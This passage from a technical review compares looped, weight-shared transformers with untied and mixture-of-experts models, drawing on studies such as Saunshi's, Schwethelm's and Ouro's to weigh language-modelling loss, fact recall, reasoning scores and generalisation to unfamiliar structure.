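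Using separate parts for each loop also makes it harder to run more loops than in training. A model with nine routers has no trained router for a tenth loop, and a model with separate attention for 16 passes has no trained attention for a seventeenth. Someone could reuse the last router or attention layer, but it wasn't trained for that position. Sharing the router and attention across loops avoids this problem but makes language modelling somewhat worse.

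There is also an argument that experts should help. Separate experts could keep operations from interfering with each other, and a router that responds only to the operation needed would work equally well in any loop. Neither argument has much evidence behind it, because only Tan's logic task tested a model with several experts on unfamiliar structure. There is even less evidence on whether experts help without weight sharing, since none of these studies tested an untied MoE model on new combinations, deeper nesting or longer chains.

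### The four models that a test needs

To separate the effects of experts and sharing, an experiment has to train dense and MoE models, each with shared layers and with untied layers. The table shows which of these four combinations the most relevant studies include.

| Study and task | Dense, untied | Dense, shared | MoE, untied | MoE, shared | Unfamiliar structure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, logic | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
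| Tan and colleagues, CFQ | Earlier result | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Csordás and colleagues, text | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jaggi, text | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lee and colleagues, text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues, text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Chen's untied models run the same blocks only once, so they are shallower than the looped models. Lee's team compared four models at equal training computation, each with an effective depth of 16 layers. In their fitted curves, the untied MoE model predicts text best, followed by the looped MoE, the untied dense and the looped dense models.

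The differences are small, and the models rank differently on another of Lee's measurements. At the largest training budget, perplexity was 34.8 for both untied models, 35.9 for the looped MoE model and 36.2 for the dense looped one. Average scores on eight benchmarks ranged from 36.9% to 37.2%, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points between runs. Experts may reduce the performance lost by sharing weights in language models, but these benchmark scores are too close to confirm it.

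With all four models, one can calculate whether experts change the benefit of sharing:

(MoE shared − MoE untied) − (dense shared − dense untied)

In Lee's perplexity figures, sharing raises prediction error by 0.039 nats in the dense models and by 0.031 in the MoE models, so the increase is 0.008 nats smaller with experts. The same calculation using accuracy on unfamiliar problems would show whether experts change the effect of sharing on generalisation, but it would need many runs. If the average accuracy for each of the four kinds of model (dense and MoE, with and without sharing) has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the result has a standard error of 10 points.

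Kohli's two-hop experiment would be a good starting point, because it already compares looped and untied dense models at equal depth and computation, and only the looped one succeeded. Adding an untied MoE model with the same active computation would test whether extra storage can replace sharing, and adding a looped MoE model would test whether the looped model's success survives routing. Since the dense looped model already does well on two hops, any improvement from experts would be easier to see in training time or on longer chains.

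## Do the advantages carry over to language models trained on ordinary text?

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models trained on one kind of problem. A language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which requires stored facts as well as procedures. If sharing weights helps with repeated operations but leaves less room for facts, a looped language model should improve on some tasks and get worse on others.

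The usual measure of a language model is its loss on text it hasn't seen. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The unit is the nat, since the logarithm is natural. An average loss of 2.30 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 10% for the right token. A loss 0.01 nats higher lowers that probability to 9.9%, and a loss 0.1 nats higher lowers it to about 9%. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a loss of 2.30 nats is a perplexity of 10.

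### Fewer facts, better reasoning

Saunshi and colleagues' small looped models nearly matched much larger untied ones on addition and p-hop. They also trained language models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. They compared the results with an untied model that had 24 layers and about a billion weights. The looped models repeated blocks of four to 12 layers to reach the same effective depth, while shallow models ran the same blocks once. All columns except perplexity give accuracy in per cent.

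| Model | Perplexity | Facts from memory | Answers in a given passage | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied, 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers × 2 loops | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 4 layers × 6 loops | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

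The reasoning primitives are small artificial tasks that require no stored facts, such as looking up the value of a variable. Both looped models beat the 24-layer model on these tasks, although they predict text less well and recall fewer facts. On maths, one looped model does better than the 24-layer model and the other does worse.

Saunshi's team also calculated how much of the gap between the shallow and the 24-layer model looping closed:

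(looped − shallow) / (24-layer − shallow)

Across the four block sizes, looping closed 34% to 48% of the gap in perplexity, 37% to 58% in recalling facts, and 131% to 153% in reasoning primitives.

Another model stored 12 layers but looped only the middle four, running them four times. It recalled facts almost as well as the 24-layer model (11.0%), but scored 28.3% on maths, six points below the model that looped all 12 layers. Two looped designs with the same number of weights and the same amount of computation can therefore differ by more than the five-point lead over the untied model, and the table gives only one number per model.

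The team also compared the 12-layer models at points in training when they had the same perplexity. The models recalled facts about equally well, but the looped model did better on questions about passages and on maths. This comparison can't separate the effect of sharing weights from the effect of depth, because the looped model was twice as deep.

### Layers that are similar but not identical

A second experiment by Saunshi's team addresses that problem. They trained the untied 24-layer model with an added term that lowers the loss when successive blocks have similar weights. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two sets of weights, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. Every layer still had its own weights, so the model's size, depth and computation stayed the same.

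With four-layer blocks and a strong reward, the cosines reached about 0.98 or more. Perplexity barely changed, from 7.40 to 7.38, but accuracy rose from 29.3% to 36.4% on maths and from 47.5% to 57.2% on reasoning primitives. Factual recall improved slightly, from 11.2% to 12.5%. A cosine of 0.98 may leave enough room to store different facts in different layers, since the component of one block's weights perpendicular to the other's still has about a fifth of their length.

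A weaker reward for similarity between layers, with the same block size, lowered accuracy on the primitives to 42.5%, so either the layers have to be very similar or the scores vary a lot between runs. Strong rewards with larger blocks gave 50.7% to 56.3%, all above the ordinary model's score. Among the language-model results, this is the best evidence that similarity between layers helps with reasoning, because the models are the same size and use the same amount of computation.

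### What is one more loop worth?

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the price of sharing in distinct layers. They trained 116 models on educational web text, all with an effective depth of 20. The first two and last two layers ran once. The 16 layers in between were either all distinct or came from a block of eight, four or two layers looped two, four or eight times. They fitted the loss with

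L = E + A(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

Here N_once is the number of weights outside the loop, N_rec the number in the looped block, r the number of loops and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the runs. Running a block r times would be as good as having r distinct blocks if φ were 1, and no better than running it once if φ were 0. The estimate of φ was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

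With four loops, the block is as useful as about 1.9 distinct blocks (4^0.46) but takes as much computation as four. Counting the four layers outside the loop, the model performs like one with 4 + 4 × 1.9 = 11.6 distinct layers, or 58% of the 20-layer stack. A looped model with 410 million weights therefore predicts text about as well as an untied one with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as an untied one with a billion.

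With equal training compute, the best looped models had a higher loss than the best untied ones, by 0.03 to 0.06 nats with two loops, 0.05 to 0.08 with four and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. The gap didn't close with more training. In a pair of runs with about 20 times the largest of these compute budgets, the four-loop model was still 0.061 nats worse.

*Truncate or Not?* found a lower price for two loops. Its looped models trailed untied ones of equal width by only 0.009 to 0.017 nats, and widening them reversed the gap at the cost of more computation. Its scaling law, based on nearly 600 runs, replaces r^φ with a factor that levels off. If gradients flow through all T loops, a block is worth

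g(T) = exp(1.11 × (1 − T^(−1.26)))

distinct blocks. The two formulas give quite different values:

| Loops | Schwethelm and colleagues | *Truncate or Not?* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| No limit | No ceiling | 3.0 |

The studies defined the value of a loop differently. Schwethelm's team kept the depth at 20 by shrinking the block. The other team kept the block the same and let extra loops make the model deeper, so its values include the benefit of depth. Those values also overstate how well looping a block compares with using untied copies of it. For the equal-width comparison, the law predicted a gap of 0.003 to 0.004 nats, much smaller than the actual gap.

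Both studies conclude that an untied model gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation when model size is unrestricted. Looping makes more sense when memory is limited. At the largest of three budgets in *Truncate or Not?*, a two-loop model with 344 million weights came within 0.0014 nats of an untied one with 471 million, a difference smaller than its standard error. With 8% more computation, the looped model had a loss 0.007 nats lower.

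The value of a loop also depends on how the model is designed and trained. Schwethelm's team raised φ to 0.65 by keeping two parallel versions of the hidden state and mixing them between loops. They didn't make a similar change to the untied model, which might have improved too. Sending gradients through only the last half of the loops lowered φ to 0.38.

### Does the reasoning advantage survive a matched comparison?

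Schwethelm and colleagues also tested their models on the kinds of task that Saunshi's team used. They measured the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy. The loss reflects small changes even when the model still answers wrongly. The table shows the two large runs, which used the same width and 47 billion training tokens.

| Task | Untied | Four loops | Difference in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
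| Facts from memory | 2.123 | 2.204 | +0.081 |
| Reading a passage | 0.980 | 1.030 | +0.050 |
| Maths word problems | 1.494 | 1.522 | +0.028 |
| Reasoning primitives | 0.802 | 0.797 | −0.005 |

The order matches Saunshi's results, with the largest loss on stored facts and none on the primitives. But the looped model only matches the unlooped model on the primitives, whereas Saunshi's looped models were clearly ahead. These are single runs, and when Schwethelm's team trained smaller models three times each, the differences on maths and primitives were no larger than the variation between runs. Both studies show a loss in stored facts, but only Saunshi's shows a gain in reasoning. The studies also differ in their training text, amount of training and way of scoring, any of which could affect the results.

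### Huginn and Ouro

The best-known looped language models are much larger. Huginn, which loops four of its eight stored layers, and Ouro, which loops its whole stack, have up to about three billion weights and were trained on up to trillions of tokens. Schwethelm and colleagues note that such models often match much larger models that don't share weights, but that each loop adds to the compute needed for training. Huginn's training sends gradients through only the last few loops. In Schwethelm and colleagues' experiments, this kind of shortcut made each loop less valuable.

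In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, on 7.7 trillion tokens. Both run four loops. The table compares their scores, in per cent, with those of untied models from the same period.

| Model | Knowledge (MMLU) | Mixed reasoning (BBH) | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
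| Ouro 1.4B | 67.4 | 71.0 | 78.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.2 | 71.0 | 72.9 | 59.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.4 | 66.3 | 68.7 | 68.6 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 74.6 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.6 | 77.7 | 83.1 | 62.3 |

Ouro performs as well as models that take up about three times as much memory, but it needs more computation than they do. With four loops, the 1.4B model performs about 5.6 billion weight uses per token, more than a 4B model, and the 2.6B model performs about 10.4 billion, more than an 8B model.

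Training computation wasn't matched either. Multiplying weights by loops and training tokens gives a rough estimate of it. Ouro 1.4B ran eight loops for its first three trillion tokens, then four because training was unstable. Its total is about 60 × 10²¹, compared with 144 × 10²¹ for Qwen3 4B and 16 × 10²¹ for Gemma 3 4B. Extra training computation could therefore explain Ouro's lead over Gemma, but not its results against Qwen3.

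Differences in training data are harder to rule out. Ouro's last training stage included 90 billion tokens of questions with answers, many with worked solutions. Its largest lead over the Qwen3 models is in competition maths, where such data should help most. The scores show that a looped model can perform very well for its size, but the comparison includes no untied model trained on Ouro's data, so we can't tell how much of that performance comes from looping.

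### Storing facts and using them

Zhu and colleagues ran two smaller experiments that match the models more closely. In the first, models with 1 to 40 million weights memorised biographies of up to 500,000 invented people. Looped and untied models both stored about 2 bits per weight, so looping a model four times didn't increase how much it could memorise. An untied stack of the same effective depth would have nearly four times as many weights and could store correspondingly more.

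The second experiment tests whether models can use what they have learned. The model reads an expression with the operations first, such as + × a b c, and has to give (a × b) + c modulo 23 without writing any steps. The table shows percentage accuracy on expressions with as many operations as the longest ones in training.

| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
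| Untied, 12 layers | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 2 layers × 6 loops | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 layers × 4 loops | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 layers × 2 loops | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 2 layers, run once | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |

All but the last model have the same effective depth. On the longest expressions, the two models with the most sharing did far better than the untied one, despite having at most a quarter of its layer weights. The models were trained on every length up to the maximum, so the result shows that sharing can make a procedure easier to learn, but not whether it helps on expressions longer than those in training.

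### More loops than in training

In the small experiments, extra loops at test time sometimes let a model solve deeper problems. Zhu's team trained Ouro with four loops, then ran it with up to eight. The lower row shows results on olympiad problems for a version fine-tuned to write out its reasoning.

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | 41 | 60 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 66 | 65 | 64 |
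| Ouro 2.6B, OlympiadBench | 19 | 69 | 76 | 76 | 72 | 69 | 58 | 39 |

Performance declines slowly on MMLU after four loops but collapses on the olympiad problems. This may be because small errors in each token can accumulate over a long written solution. The smaller fine-tuned model gained about one point on most of these tests from a fifth loop before it declined too. Ouro's final training used a fixed four loops, and small models trained with a fixed number of loops often lost accuracy in the same way.

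Another experiment shows how much the hidden states change between loops. While generating text, a transformer keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens so that attention can read them. Ouro normally keeps a separate set for each loop. When Zhu's team kept only the last loop's set, the 1.4B model's accuracy on school maths stayed at 78.9%. When they kept only the first loop's set, it fell to 18.7%. Later loops therefore add information that the model needs. The experiment doesn't show whether each loop carries out one step of a calculation.

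### Letting the loops differ a little

If full sharing costs too much, each loop can get a small correction of its own. Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, gave loop l the weights

W(l) = W + B(l)A(l)

where all loops share W, and A(l) and B(l) are thin matrices that belong to one loop. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix W, a correction of rank 8 needs about 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

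In models with 300 million weights, the corrections hardly helped with two loops but clearly lowered the loss with four and eight. They added 1.1% to 4.3% to the weights outside the token tables. An untied model of twice the depth added 51.4%, but it predicted text better at similar training computation. The corrections therefore use memory more efficiently, but not computation. Like separate routers, they also limit the model to the number of loops used in training.

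Without corrections, more loops helped only up to a point. In Ekbote's smallest models, which used up to 32 loops, the gains eventually stopped or reversed.

### Is ordinary text unusually hard for shared weights?

How much sharing weights hurts performance may depend on the kind of data. *Loo-P beyond Language* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared looped and untied models on text and on three vision tasks, with equal computation within each task. Its method adjusts the contributions of attention, the feed-forward network and each loop to the hidden state.

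On text, a plain looped model with 45% fewer weights than the untied model had a loss 0.082 nats higher. The adjustments reduced this gap to 0.036 nats. On reconstructing a 3D scene from photographs, the adjusted looped model had 35% fewer weights than the untied one but estimated camera positions to within the stricter of two limits more often (77.7% of the time, compared with 74.6%). The plain looped model reached 77.5%, so the adjustments explain little of this advantage.

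Image generation gave mixed results. When generating images from written descriptions, the looped model followed the descriptions slightly better than the untied one but scored worse on a standard measure of image quality. When given only a category label, the looped model also scored worse on that measure with equal computation.

Xu and colleagues suggest that sharing works best when a model can refine the same picture or scene repeatedly, and that text needs more distinct operations. Their explanation fits the argument for sharing, but the tasks also differ in data, architecture and training objective, so we can't tell from the comparison why sharing works better on some tasks than others.

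### Better scores or unfamiliar structure?

To test a model on unfamiliar structure, researchers need to know what its training data left out. Kohli's team knew this because they generated every question and kept some facts out of all the two-hop ones. Nobody can check trillions of tokens of web text in the same way. Zhu's team removed overlaps with common benchmarks from the question-and-answer data in Ouro's last training stage. This guards against memorised answers, but the data can still contain many other problems that need the same steps.

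Saunshi and colleagues argue that their reasoning primitives are unrelated to the training text because a program generated them. But the Pile contains a lot of computer code, which is full of variables whose values have to be looked up, so the structure of the examples probably isn't new even though the particular examples are. The gain on these tasks suggests that looped models make better use of information in the prompt. That is useful, but it isn't evidence of systematic generalisation or depth extrapolation.

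None of these language-model comparisons controls which structures are absent from training. Researchers could control this by mixing invented facts into ordinary text and leaving some of them out of every sentence that combines two facts. They could then train a looped and an untied model on that text and test both on the missing combinations.

Kohli's looped models passed such a test, but they were trained to predict only the answers. One of Zhang and Chen's looped models also succeeded with that training, but failed when trained to predict every token, as language models are. The two-hop advantage may therefore not carry over to models trained on ordinary text.
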